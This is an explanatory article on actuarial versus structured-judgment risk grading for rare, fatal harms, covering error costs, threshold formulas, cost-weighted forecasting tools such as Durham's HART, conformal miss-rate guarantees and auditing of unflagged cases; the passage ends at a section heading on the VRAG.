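# Actuarial Scoring and Structured Professional Judgment When a Missed Case Can Be Fatal

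## Two ways to grade risk, and what a miss costs

Risk grading sorts cases by how likely they are to end in serious harm, so that police officers, social workers and clinicians can respond fastest or most strongly to the most dangerous ones. For most of its history it relied on the professional's own impression. Researchers began to test formulas against that impression in the 1920s. In the 1990s forensic psychologists developed a method in which a professional makes the final judgment using a list of factors drawn from research. The choice of method matters most when the harm is rare and permanent. Police face such cases when they decide how fast to search for a missing person, and social workers when they decide whether to investigate a report about a child. Clinicians, judges and police also face them when they fear violence and must decide whether to detain, release or protect someone.

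### What each error costs

A miss, or false negative, is a case that staff grade as not needing an urgent response but that ends in serious harm. A false alarm, or false positive, is a case that they grade as high risk although no serious harm would have occurred.

Police in England and Wales grade missing people as low, medium or high risk. Under the College of Policing's national guidance, *Risk identification, assessment and management*, harm is possible but minimal at low risk, likely but not significant at medium risk, and both significant and very likely at high risk. Officers almost always go out at once for a high-risk case. Nottinghamshire Police send no officers to cases they class as "Missing Low". If the call handler in such a case never learns that the person is suicidal, no officers are out looking, and the missing person and the family suffer the consequences. A false alarm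 takes up officers' time, so somebody else waits longer for the police. Doyle (2022), in *Missing persons*, puts missing person reports at about 12% of the work of Devon and Cornwall Police.

A child protection worker who takes a report can screen it in, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it. In a miss, the child stays with someone who goes on to injure or kill them. In a false alarm, a family goes through an unnecessary investigation, and the investigator has less time for other children. At worst, the parents lose custody. *Risk Assessment for Future Offending* (Heilbrun, Fairfax-Columbo and colleagues, 2017) lists lost custody and longer prison sentences among the possible consequences of a high-risk finding.

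When the risk is violence, the two errors usually harm different people. A wrong release harms a partner, a relative or a stranger, while a wrong detention takes months or years of liberty from the patient or prisoner. Even within this field, the harm from a false positive depends on what staff do with the grade. If police give a threatened woman an alarm she turns out not to need, they have lost only some time and equipment.

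Misses are also far more visible than false alarms. Webster (2011), in *From flipping the coin to seeing both its sides*, describes administrators who want few false alarms because they are short of beds, and no misses at all because of the inquiries and inquests that follow. A harmless man in detention cannot show that he was harmless. Webster, a psychologist who helped to write one of the main risk tools, adds that no method is fail-safe, so staff must trade one kind of error against the other. The threshold for the stronger response should depend on the cost ratio, which is the number of false alarms people judge to be as bad as one miss.

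### One case, three methods

Daniel, an invented patient aged 34, has spent eight months on a secure psychiatric ward after breaking his brother's jaw. He has an earlier assault conviction, and before his admission he drank heavily and was unemployed. On the ward he has been calm and has taken his medication. He wants to move back to his mother's house. A week before his review, he tells a nurse that he is going to finish things with his brother, who eats at the house every Sunday.

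A psychiatrist using unaided judgment reads the file, interviews Daniel and estimates his risk from experience. She may give most weight to the eight calm months and call the risk low, while a colleague with the same file may dwell on the remark to the nurse and call it high. Neither has to write down which facts counted or by how much. Hart and Logan (2011), in *Formulation of Violence Risk Using Evidence-Based Assessments*, object that nobody can tell afterwards how far research informed such a judgment.

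Actuarial scoring combines fixed items by a fixed rule. Hart and Logan's example is the Static-99, a ten-item tool for men charged with or convicted of a sexual offence. The evaluator follows the manual to give each item between 0 and 3 points, adds them up to a total between 0 and 12, and looks up the risk of a new offence over 5, 10 or 15 years. Suppose Daniel's hospital has a similar tool for violence in general. The psychiatrist gives him 2 points for past violence, 1 for drinking, 1 for unemployment and none for the other seven items. According to the manual, 18 of every 100 people with 4 points in the sample used to build the tool were violent within five years, so Daniel's estimated risk is 18%. His remark to the nurse is not an item, so it doesn't affect the estimate. Static-99 users are likewise strictly advised not to adjust the estimate, even for age, illness or completed treatment,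 and to add other actuarial tools if they want more information.

The psychiatrist could use structured professional judgment (SPJ) with the HCR-20, a list of 20 factors covering a person's history, present clinical state and future management. She rates whether each factor is present, and then how relevant it is to Daniel, on the *Rating Sheet for Version 3 of the HCR-20* (Douglas, Hart and colleagues, 2013). She marks violence, relationships, employment and substance use as present, and rates relationships as highly relevant because his quarrel is with his brother. She then writes down a scenario she fears, in which he goes home, starts drinking and attacks his brother one Sunday. To prevent it, she plans a different address, alcohol treatment, regular supervision and a warning to the brother. After planning, she judges the overall risk to be high for as long as he means to live at his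 mother's. The HCR-20 has no rule for turning the factor ratings into an overall risk level.

In this case, SPJ lets the psychiatrist use the most important fact. But the same freedom would have let her rate Daniel's risk lower because she liked him, or higher because the nurse misheard.

### Where the human enters

*Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* (Skeem and Monahan, 2011) breaks risk assessment into four steps: choosing the risk factors, measuring them, combining them, and producing the final estimate. With unaided judgment, the clinician does all four. The HCR-20 fixes the choice and measurement of factors and leaves the other two steps to the user. Its 1997 manual states that "it makes little sense to sum the number of risk factors present", since a single factor can justify a high grade. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), an actuarial tool for offenders, fixes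 all four steps, and its developers called for "the replacement of existing practice with actuarial methods".

Some tools fall between the two methods. The Classification of Violence Risk, a computer program for psychiatric patients, fixes the first three steps, but its developers advise a professional to review the result in case some rare fact bears on it. If the professional then changes the grade, the change is called an upward or downward override. Skeem and Monahan found little research on how often clinicians did this, or why.

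Police grading of the risk to missing people is near the unaided end of this scale. Officers have a list of recommended questions, but Doyle points out that research had not tested them, and the College of Policing describes its risk table as a support for professional judgment, not a replacement for it.

Even the strictest scoring needs people to pick the tool, score the items and interpret the total, as Hart and Logan observe. The tool's designers also decide what it predicts, and they often settle for a proxy outcome, a recorded event such as a new arrest that stands in for the harm itself.

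### From Meehl to structured judgment

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who counted how many of 21 factors were in each man's favour. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, whereas the count gave a prediction for every man.

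Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, turned this into a general question in a 1954 book. He separated how people gather facts from how they combine them, a distinction Grove and Lloyd regard as crucial in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*. A formula can include a nurse's impression that a patient is withdrawn, so Meehl asked only whether a person or a rule should combine the facts. He found about 20 studies that compared the two, and in every one the rule did at least as well as the clinicians.

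Later evidence supported the same result. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. The formula did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. Grove and Meehl found nothing in common among those 8, and in most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the formula. This is strong evidence against unaided judgment, but it bears much less on SPJ, because the clinicians in these studies mostly combined the facts in their heads. Some of the studies also measured accuracy by hit rate, which counts a miss and a false alarm as equal errors.

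Meehl recognized an obvious exception to following the formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and then the researcher learns that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone would drop the formula. Clinicians have cited the "broken leg" ever since to defend their overrides, but Grove and Meehl argue that most overrides must be mistakes. Say a clinician and a formula make yes-or-no predictions in 100 cases and agree in 80. They score the same on those 80, so the clinician would do better overall only by being right in more than 10 of the other 20. The studies show that clinicians do not beat formulas overall. Clinicians seldom have evidence as clear as a hip cast, whose effect is certain.

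Grove and Meehl conceded a gap in this argument. In many disagreements with a formula, the clinician has weighed the ordinary facts differently or inconsistently, rather than spotted a "broken leg", a rare fact the formula leaves out. Overrides based on real broken legs might improve predictions, but the other disagreements could hide the gain. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds, and they advised clinicians to depart from a formula only on very clear grounds.

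A second gap matters more when a miss can be fatal. Suppose the clinician's 20 departures are all upward, and 4 of them are right. That is a bad hit rate, but it means the clinician caught 4 people the formula would have missed, along with 16 false alarms. Whether that trade is worth making depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

Critics of scoring have also argued that we can learn almost nothing about one person from a group rate. Hart and two colleagues wrote in 2007 that the margins of error around an individual estimate make it "virtually meaningless". Skeem and Monahan agree with the reply that wide margins come with any yes-or-no outcome, so the objection would discredit SPJ too. They borrow an example from Grove and Meehl, in which a prisoner who must play Russian roulette only once still has every reason to choose a revolver with one live round over a revolver with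 five.

SPJ grew out of dissatisfaction with both older methods. Heilbrun and colleagues recount that about two thirds of clinicians' predictions of violence were wrong in studies from the 1970s, and nearly half in later ones. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), a death penalty case, the American Psychiatric Association told the US Supreme Court that such predictions were often wrong, but the court let juries hear them anyway. Actuarial formulas were more accurate but gave little help in deciding what to do next. Webster and colleagues published the first HCR-20 in 1995, drawing on research and the opinions of practising clinicians. They revised this version, which Webster remembers as "rather rough and tumble", in 1997. Other SPJ tools followed for sexual violence, domestic violence and young offenders. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured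 Professional Judgment* reviews meta-analyses in which SPJ tools performed about as well as actuarial ones.

### Counting the errors

Researchers evaluate these methods by comparing the grades with what happened to the people graded. The counts below are invented, but the share of high-risk grades and the share of people harmed are close to those Doyle found in 92,681 missing person records from Devon and Cornwall.

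| | Came to harm | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded high | 200 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Graded lower | 200 | 8,400 | 8,600 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all cases in which harm occurs, is 4%. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of harmful cases that the method flags, here 200 of 400, or 50%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged, here 8,400 of 9,600, or 87.5%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that end in harm, here 14%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that end without harm, here 98%.

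The 98% is falsely reassuring, because the grades still miss 200 cases. Overall accuracy is just as poor a guide. These grades are right in 86% of cases, but an officer who graded nobody as high risk would be right in 96%.

Many studies report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For this table it is 0.69, if ties count as half. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it easier to compare studies but misleads anyone who has to staff a response. If only 40 people in the 10,000 came to harm, as might be true of the gravest harms, the same sensitivity and specificity would give the same AUC, but the officers would flag 1,265 people to find 20 of the 40.

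The harm column also depends on complete records, because a missed case looks like a success when nobody records the harm. Missing People's *My world was falling apart*, research by a British charity, found that over 75% of missing adults had experienced harm, against 10% in the national police-based statistics. Part of that gap may reflect who contacts a charity. For children, Missing People's *From what I've experienced it will go bad every single time* reported harm in 7% of incidents in police records and 12% in the charity's own interviews with returned children.

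### When the response prevents the harm

A false alarm is a case in which no harm would have occurred without a response, but the records show only whether harm occurred after the police or the hospital had responded. Suppose the table shows what would have happened if nobody had searched for anyone, and fast searches then save half of the 200 people in danger whom officers graded high. The records will now show 100 harmed people among the 1,400 graded high. The positive predictive value falls from 14% to 7% and sensitivity from 50% to 33%, although officers graded every case as before. If the searches had saved all 200, all 1,400 high grades would appear in the records as false alarms.

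Doyle names this as a limit of the Devon and Cornwall study, since nobody can know how many people police kept from harm. Detention makes the problem worse, because a man on a locked ward cannot attack his brother at lunch, whether or not he would have. The problem especially affects SPJ, because the method includes a plan to prevent the violence. If Daniel moves to another address and nothing happens, his "high" rating goes into the records as a mistake. Actuarial tools have the same problem because of the cases their designers used. If police have always searched hardest for people with a certain feature, and found them in time, a formula built on those records will give that feature too few points.

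Grove and Meehl argue that anyone who picks an intervention is already predicting that things will go worse without it. They are answering clinicians who consider prediction irrelevant because their job is to change what happens. To check whether things would have gone worse, researchers need comparable cases that got a different response for reasons unrelated to their risk.

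## How unequal costs should set the threshold

Take one report about one child. If nobody responds, grave harm follows with probability p, and that harm has a cost L. A response costs c, which covers the staff time and also the distress it brings to the family, and it prevents a share e of the harm. A social worker who does nothing faces an average cost of pL. If she responds, she pays c for certain, and the harm that the response fails to prevent still costs (1 − e)pL on average. Responding is the better choice when

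c + (1 − e)pL < pL, or p > c/(eL).

The threshold is therefore c/(eL). Suppose people judge the harm to be as bad as 400 visits, and a visit prevents half of it. The threshold is then 1/(0.5 × 400), or 0.5%. If a visit prevents only a tenth of the harm, the threshold rises to 2.5%, because a less effective response needs a higher risk to justify it, however severe the harm.

Textbooks write the threshold differently, as C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) derives this formula from expected costs, following the computer scientist Charles Elkan. The two formulas agree if the cost of each error is measured as the extra cost compared with the right decision. A false alarm then costs c, because doing nothing would have cost nothing. A miss costs eL − c, because a response would have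 cost c and reduced the expected loss by eL. The textbook formula becomes c/(c + eL − c), which is c/(eL), or c/L if the response always works (e = 1).

If a miss is as bad as R false alarms, the threshold is 1/(1 + R). The threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally bad, 9% when R is 10, and 1% when R is 99. The College of Policing's wording for high risk requires harm to be "very likely", which would put the threshold above 50% if officers took it literally. That would be right only if a miss were no worse than a false alarm. In structured professional judgment there is usually no probability to compare with a threshold, so the assessor's value of R goes unstated. Two assessors can agree on every fact about a patient and still grade him differently because one is more afraid of a miss.

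If L has no limit, c/(eL) shrinks to zero, and everyone whose risk is above zero needs a response. That fails even for someone who cares only about preventing deaths, because staff can't spend the same hours on other cases. If the time spent on one response would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a death in another case, then c is at least L/1,000, and the threshold can't fall below 0.1%, whatever value anyone puts on a life.

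### Ten thousand reports

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 reports, of which 100 will end in grave harm, and has a tool with an AUC of 0.75. Assume that the scores of harmful and harmless cases follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.75 then means that the centers of the curves are 0.95 standard deviations apart, which determines how many harmful and harmless cases each threshold would flag.

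| Reports flagged | Harmful cases caught | False alarms | Risk at the threshold | Cost ratio that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 3 | 20 | 9.1% | 10 |
| 500 | 24 | 476 | 3.0% | 32 |
| 1,030 | 37 | 990 | 2.1% | 46 |
| 3,040 | 67 | 2,970 | 1.0% | 95 |
| 7,570 | 95 | 7,480 | 0.3% | 300 |

(Each figure is rounded separately.)

The last column uses the same condition that *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) applies to blood tests. At the best cut-off, a slight increase would add as much expected cost from misses as it would save from false alarms, given the base rate. Here the base rate is 1%, so there are 99 harmless reports for every harmful one. With a cost ratio of 10, the agency should flag a report only if its score is at least 9.9 times as common among harmful cases as among harmless ones. Hardly any scores are. With a tool this good, the agency would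 flag only 22 reports and miss 97 of the 100 harmful cases, even though the ratio treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

The number of false alarms for each extra harmful case caught also rises as more reports are flagged. It is 67 when flags increase from 1,030 to 3,040, and about 160 when they increase from there to 7,570. The last five harmful cases are scattered among the 2,430 lowest-scoring reports. The effectiveness of the response matters as much as the cost ratio. The visit that prevents half of the harm, with its threshold of 0.5%, would justify flagging about 6,000 of these reports, while the visit that prevents a tenth would justify flagging about 750.

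### When the team is full

Most agencies can't respond to 6,000 reports. If a team can handle K cases, it makes sense to rank the reports and take the top K, so capacity sets the threshold. The cost ratio then doesn't affect who gets a response. If managers decide that a miss is twice as bad as they had thought, the ranking and the cut-off stay the same. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) starts from Elkan's threshold and adjusts it to fit a capacity limit.

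The size of the team should still depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A team with 500 places can take people with a risk of 3.0% or higher, which is the right threshold if a miss is as bad as 32 false alarms. If a director says that a miss is as bad as 95 false alarms, the team needs about 3,040 places, and the director should either ask for the money to fund them or acknowledge that the team is using a lower ratio.

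When a team is already at capacity, a false alarm also displaces another report. If a supervisor adds 100 reports with a 1% risk to a full list, 100 reports with a risk of 3% or more are pushed off it. The team picks up about one harmful case and loses about three. Rules that let staff raise a grade but never lower it cause this kind of loss whenever the team has no spare capacity.

Money can also go into a better tool. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares the two investments for programmes that look for the people in greatest need. Its prediction-access ratio is the gain from a little more capacity divided by the gain from slightly better prediction. In the paper's model, and in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, extra capacity usually gave the larger gain, except where the tool explained almost none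 or almost all of the differences between people. In the worked example, raising capacity from 500 to 1,030 places increases the number of cases caught from 24 to 37, while raising the AUC from 0.75 to 0.80 at 500 places increases it to about 32. But doubling a team probably costs much more than improving a formula, and the paper recommends extra capacity only if its cost relative to better prediction is below the ratio.

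Their result may not apply here, because they assume that a false alarm does no harm. That is reasonable for job counselling but wrong for a child protection investigation. Their proofs also cover only cases where the group in need is at least 15% of the population, or where capacity is no larger than that group. They do not cover a team that can see 5% of reports when the harm has a base rate of 1%.

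### Training a tool to prefer false alarms

Developers can build the cost ratio into a tool while they train it, instead of moving the threshold on a finished score. Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, did this for Philadelphia's probation and parole department. Each officer supervised 150 to 200 people, and the department wanted a special unit for those most likely to kill. Of 30,000 cases in the training data, 322 (about 1.1%) led to a charge of homicide or attempted homicide within two years. An ordinary logistic regression flagged two people, one of them correctly.

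The department's administrators did not regard false alarms as "especially troubling", since a flagged person would only get more supervision and services. When the researchers pressed them for a number, they judged a miss to be about ten times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers then trained a random forest, a large collection of voting decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the cases. They gave people who were later charged a larger share of each sample, which made the forest more likely to flag people. They adjusted the shares until the forest produced 1,764 false alarms and 185 misses, a ratio close to ten to one.

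On 33,190 new cases, the forest flagged 2,340 people, of whom 147 later faced a charge. It missed 198 others who were charged, so it identified 43% of all those charged. The risk in the flagged group was 6.3%, against 1.0% overall. This is a good result for such a rare outcome.

Ten false alarms for every miss is a ratio of counts, not of costs. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 10, as the administrators had it, the forecasts cost 2,193 for the false alarms and 1,980 for the misses, or 4,173 in all. Flagging nobody would have cost 3,450. The forecasts are worth having only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The administrators may well have believed that, since they thought the extra services might be a good idea regardless, but the ratio they gave didn't reflect it. The outcome data are also uncertain. Fewer than half of Philadelphia's murders appeared to lead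 to an arrest, so some of the "false alarms" may be killers whom the police never caught.

For a later tool, the same department chose a ratio of 2.6, according to the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs. Geoffrey Barnes, who worked on both tools, insisted in the same source that the agency's leaders must choose the ratio because they have to live with the errors. He is right that they should choose, but they would choose better if they first saw how many people each ratio flags and how many it misses.

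Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, built its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) using the same method, with Barnes's help. HART graded people in custody as high risk if it forecast a serious offence within two years, moderate if it forecast a lesser offence, and low if it forecast none. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, tested it on 14,882 custody events from 2013 that the developers had not used. The developers had set the cost ratios mainly to avoid giving a low grade to someone who then commits a serious offence. That happened 108 times, in 2.4% of the low grades.

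The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* describes HART as "98% accurate" at avoiding the most dangerous error. That figure should be compared with the base rate, since 88% of all custody events led to no serious offence. The risk of a serious offence was 2.4% after a low grade, against 11.9% overall, which is a useful drop but less striking than "98%" suggests. HART also gave a moderate grade to 726 people who went on to commit a serious offence. A moderate grade made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that Durham offered in place of prosecution, so for many purposes these were misses too.

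The balance of errors also shifted between the construction data and the 2013 data. HART gave a high grade to 73% of those who went on to commit a serious offence in the construction data, but to only 53% in 2013. Urwin concludes that the tool had grown more cautious, which is true if only the two most extreme errors are counted. For each serious offender it graded low, HART gave a high grade to 3.1 people who committed no offence, up from 2.2. But the ratio of all wrong high grades to all serious offenders graded moderate or low fell from 2.8 to 2.2, which means the tool had become less cautious. Recorded sexual offences, which nearly always counted as serious, rose steeply around that time, and the cost ratio in the training data could not adjust.

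A police force that wants to keep its chosen ratio has to keep retraining the tool. Durham stopped using HART in 2021, and Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* quotes the force as saying this was because of the resources it needed "to constantly refine and refresh the model".

Cost-weighted training has also helped predict domestic abuse. Grogger, Ivandic and Kirchmaier (2020), in *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*, found that conventional police predictions were less accurate than a rule that used only the base rate. A random forest using the same police questionnaire did better, on the assumption that misses are worse than false alarms.

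### Guaranteeing a miss rate

An agency may prefer to name a miss rate it can accept and work backwards. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method that does this for any score. The agency takes n past harmful cases that played no part in building the tool and scores them. It then sets the threshold as high as it can while keeping

(misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

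where α is the miss rate it will accept. With 99 past cases and a limit of 10%, the threshold may leave nine of them unflagged. The added 1 treats the next harmful case as though it were a miss. If that case comes from the same mix as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10%.

The proof assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that their order does not matter. It also assumes that flagging more cases never produces more misses, and that there is an upper limit on how bad a single error can be, as there is when every miss counts as 1. The method does not use L or c, so the agency has to reflect its view of the costs in its choice of α.

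The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of past cases that the agency might have drawn, so it may not hold for the one set the agency has. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) tested a version of the method on software that judges, during gallbladder surgery, whether the surgeon can see enough to cut safely. When the researchers redrew the calibration cases many times, 19 to 32% of the resulting systems exceeded at least one of their error limits. *OraRefer* (2026), on screening for mouth cancer from photographs, uses a stricter rule that holds with a chosen confidence. To be 95% sure of catching 90% of patients who need referral, it requires at least 29 such patients in the calibration data. Its formulas also give the minimum for other targets.

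| Miss rate to guarantee | Past harmful cases needed, guarantee on average | Past harmful cases needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These counts include only harmful cases, so a children's service that sees two deaths a year would have to wait about a decade before it could guarantee a miss rate of 5%, even on average. It could use a broader outcome such as serious injury, but the guarantee would then apply to that outcome as a whole and would not limit the miss rate for deaths specifically.

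Guaranteeing a limit on missed cases doesn't make the score more accurate. With the tool in the worked example, a limit of 5% means flagging about three quarters of all reports. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) describes an extreme case in software that checks orders for synthetic DNA against known toxins. When the toxin came from a family of organisms missing from the reference list, the usual similarity score barely separated it from a harmless protein, and the method met its limit by flagging every order. Adding two better signals brought false alarms to zero in nine of ten tests, with no toxin missed in any of them. Even then, Hasan could certify a miss rate no lower than 24 to 49%, because the new toxins differed so much from those in the calibration data.

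Agencies also need to check which cases a guarantee covers. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined systems that clear some patients without human review, and showed that a guarantee about all patients ensures little for the rare harmful cases. If the system covers the true outcome in a share 1 − α of all cases and the base rate is π, it is only guaranteed to cover at least a share 1 − α/π of the harmful cases. For their lung cancer patients, with a base rate of 22.8% and α set at 10%, that floor is 56%. With a base rate of 1% it is zero, so a system could miss every harmful case and still meet the guarantee. Calibrating separately on the harmful cases solves the problem, but their pilot had so few of them that almost every patient went back to human review.

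Exchangeability is the condition most likely to fail in police and social work. Two studies from other fields found that coverage fell below its target when the data changed. *The dashboard says "perfect"* applied a related method with a 90% target to network intrusion data from a different year, and coverage fell to between 15% and 38%. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, coverage was about 85% against a 95% target when the researchers moved from one group of cancer patients to another. Successful responses also distort the calibration set, because a child whom staff found in time never enters it. The set then holds mostly cases that staff overlooked or couldn't help, so a threshold based on it may suit future cases poorly.

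The 2022 method cannot limit the share of flagged cases that turn out to be harmless, because that share can go up or down as the threshold moves. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantees to losses of this kind. One of its examples is predicting reoffending, where the aim is to reduce bias across overlapping race and sex groups. The extension might eventually let an agency limit false alarms as well as misses.

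### Passing the uncertain cases to a person

A tool can also decline to grade a case and hand it to a human. Designers usually test this in simulations that assume the person then decides as well as they would have without the tool. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination of these. They decided three cases alone and then six with an AI. The AI showed all its predictions to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. For the other half, it replaced those likely to mislead with the message "the model defers to you".

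| On conditions where the AI was likely to mislead | Treatment accuracy | Missed treatments | Unneeded treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI shows its predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The clinicians seem to have taken a deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to tick a box beforehand confirming that it wasn't one. The share of missed treatments was 13 points higher than when they worked alone among the 181 who had never used such a tool at work, and 2 points higher among the 78 who had. The second group were older and more often physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference. The researchers also used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, hiding every wrong one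 and a few right ones, and no real tool could choose that well. The cases were written descriptions, and clinicians might take more care over a patient in front of them.

When a missed case can be fatal, abstention adds the wrong kind of error if staff take an ungraded case to be safe. An agency that uses abstention could prevent this by treating every ungraded case as urgent until someone has looked at it. Li and colleagues do something similar, clearing a patient only on a definite low-risk result and leaving everyone else for a human to assess.

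Reviewing the cases a tool passes on also uses up capacity. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the cost of passing on a case as dependent on the reviewers' queue, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets a reviewer's accuracy change with the work already done. Both are more realistic than assuming a fixed cost per case. A tool that sends its hundred hardest reports to one tired duty officer has met its own standard, but the hundredth child may get a worse decision than the tool would have made.

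### Checking the cases nobody flagged

Staff learn most about the cases they respond to, so the errors they discover are mostly false alarms. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves that, in search systems that must not overlook relevant items, labels on the selected items "certify nothing about missed mass", meaning the relevant items that were not selected. Likewise, however carefully an agency studies the cases it graded high-risk, it can't learn from them how many harmful cases it graded low.

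Waiting for deaths is also a weak test of low-risk grades. If the true risk of death in a low-risk case is p, the chance of no deaths in n cases is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% only when p is above about 3/n. After 1,000 low-risk cases without a death, the risk could still be 3 in 1,000. If one missing person in 1,000 dies, a force that assigned low grades at random would have a 37% chance of having no deaths in 1,000 low-risk cases.

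A random check is more informative because the agency picks some low-risk cases by lottery and gives each the full assessment that a high-risk case would get. Suppose the agency in the worked example flags 1,030 reports, which leaves 63 harmful cases among the other 8,970. If it checks 300 of those at random, it will find about two of the 63 on average, and can help them. But there is a 12% chance that it finds none, and even then there could still be up to 90 harmful cases in the unflagged group. To show that the risk among low grades is below 0.1%, the agency would need about 3,000 checks that find no harmful cases.

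Researchers have looked for ways to check a tool's decisions with less auditing. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses random auditing as its baseline because the guarantee on the error rate holds whatever the tool does, but keeping that rate to 10% this way requires auditing 90% of decisions. The alternative methods use the tool's confidence in each decision to choose what to audit, which probably saves a lot of labelling. In risk grading, the worst miss is a case where the tool was confident and wrong, so an agency would be unwise to drop random audits.

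*Hidden Tails* (2026) deals with outcomes that an earlier decision prevents anyone from observing. For example, a bank that turns down a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. The paper proposes directing audits to the cases whose outcomes would be most informative. It also warns that extra checks may fall mainly on particular groups and expose sensitive information about them, which is a concern in social work too. A family picked by the lottery has done nothing to attract attention, so the visit should be light, and the agency should decide in advance what it will do with whatever it learns.

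### False alarms and liberty

Under the rule so far, a large enough L can outweigh any number of false alarms. To catch 95 of the 100 harmful cases in the worked example, the agency must respond to 79 harmless ones for each harmful one it catches. That is a heavy workload if the response is a phone call, but few people would accept detention at that rate, even if the calculation favoured it.

One reply is that the formula already accounts for liberty, because c includes the response's effect on the person. Suppose a grave harm is as bad as 1,000 phone calls or five wrongful detentions. If both responses always work, the threshold is 0.1% for the call and 20% for the detention. Fewer than one of the 10,000 reports would score high enough for detention. So for a rare harm and a tool of this quality, the formula gives almost no support for detaining anyone on the score alone, even without an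 appeal to rights. It can still justify thousands of phone calls to prevent the same harm.

That answers much of the objection, but it still depends on somebody's figure for how many wrongful detentions equal one death. Someone who thinks that people have a right not to lose their liberty over something they haven't done will reject any such figure, and adding up harms across different people can't settle the matter. That view sets a separate limit that applies whatever L is, either no detention below some fixed probability or none without evidence about the particular person. Berk and colleagues kept to a limit of this sort. They made forecasts only for people already serving a sentence in the community, and used them to decide how closely to supervise those people, not whether to return them to prison. Even so, one of the predictors was the size of the Black population in a person's postcode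 area. Two people with the same record could get different forecasts because of their neighbours, so the harm from false alarms did not fall evenly.

Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, used the experience with HART to draw up a checklist on which a police force justifies any precautionary approach to misses and says whether it can defend its rates of both errors. They also argue that police should not use algorithms at all for some decisions, such as those that affect the right to life or a fair trial. The worry is reasonable for an unproven tool, but such a ban would rule out scoring in exactly the cases where a miss is fatal. Custody officers without a tool would still release some people and hold others, using a risk threshold that nobody has written down. When Durham's officers made their own forecasts alongside HART, they put 61% of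 people in the moderate group and avoided both extremes. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports that HART did slightly better overall than the custody sergeants over a two-year pilot. A limit on how many harmless people the police may detain should therefore apply to officers' own judgments too, and a force can check whether officers keep to it only if they record a forecast for each person.

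## Violence risk: studies that test the methods against later violence

Most studies of violence risk compare the ratings given to patients leaving secure psychiatric hospitals, or to prisoners on release, with their later behavior. In *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 studies of released patients that followed them for between 3 months and 16 years.

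In 33 of the 50 studies, the researchers graded each patient from the file as it stood at release, then compared the grade with what had happened since. This saves years of waiting, and it works if the raters don't know the outcome. But the raters see only what somebody wrote down, so they would miss a remark like the one Daniel made to the nurse if it never reached the file.

The studies usually measure later violence by new charges or convictions. Only three of the 50 studies asked patients, or people who knew them, about violence, so the others usually did not count violence that nobody reported.

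### The VRAG: twelve items with fixed points

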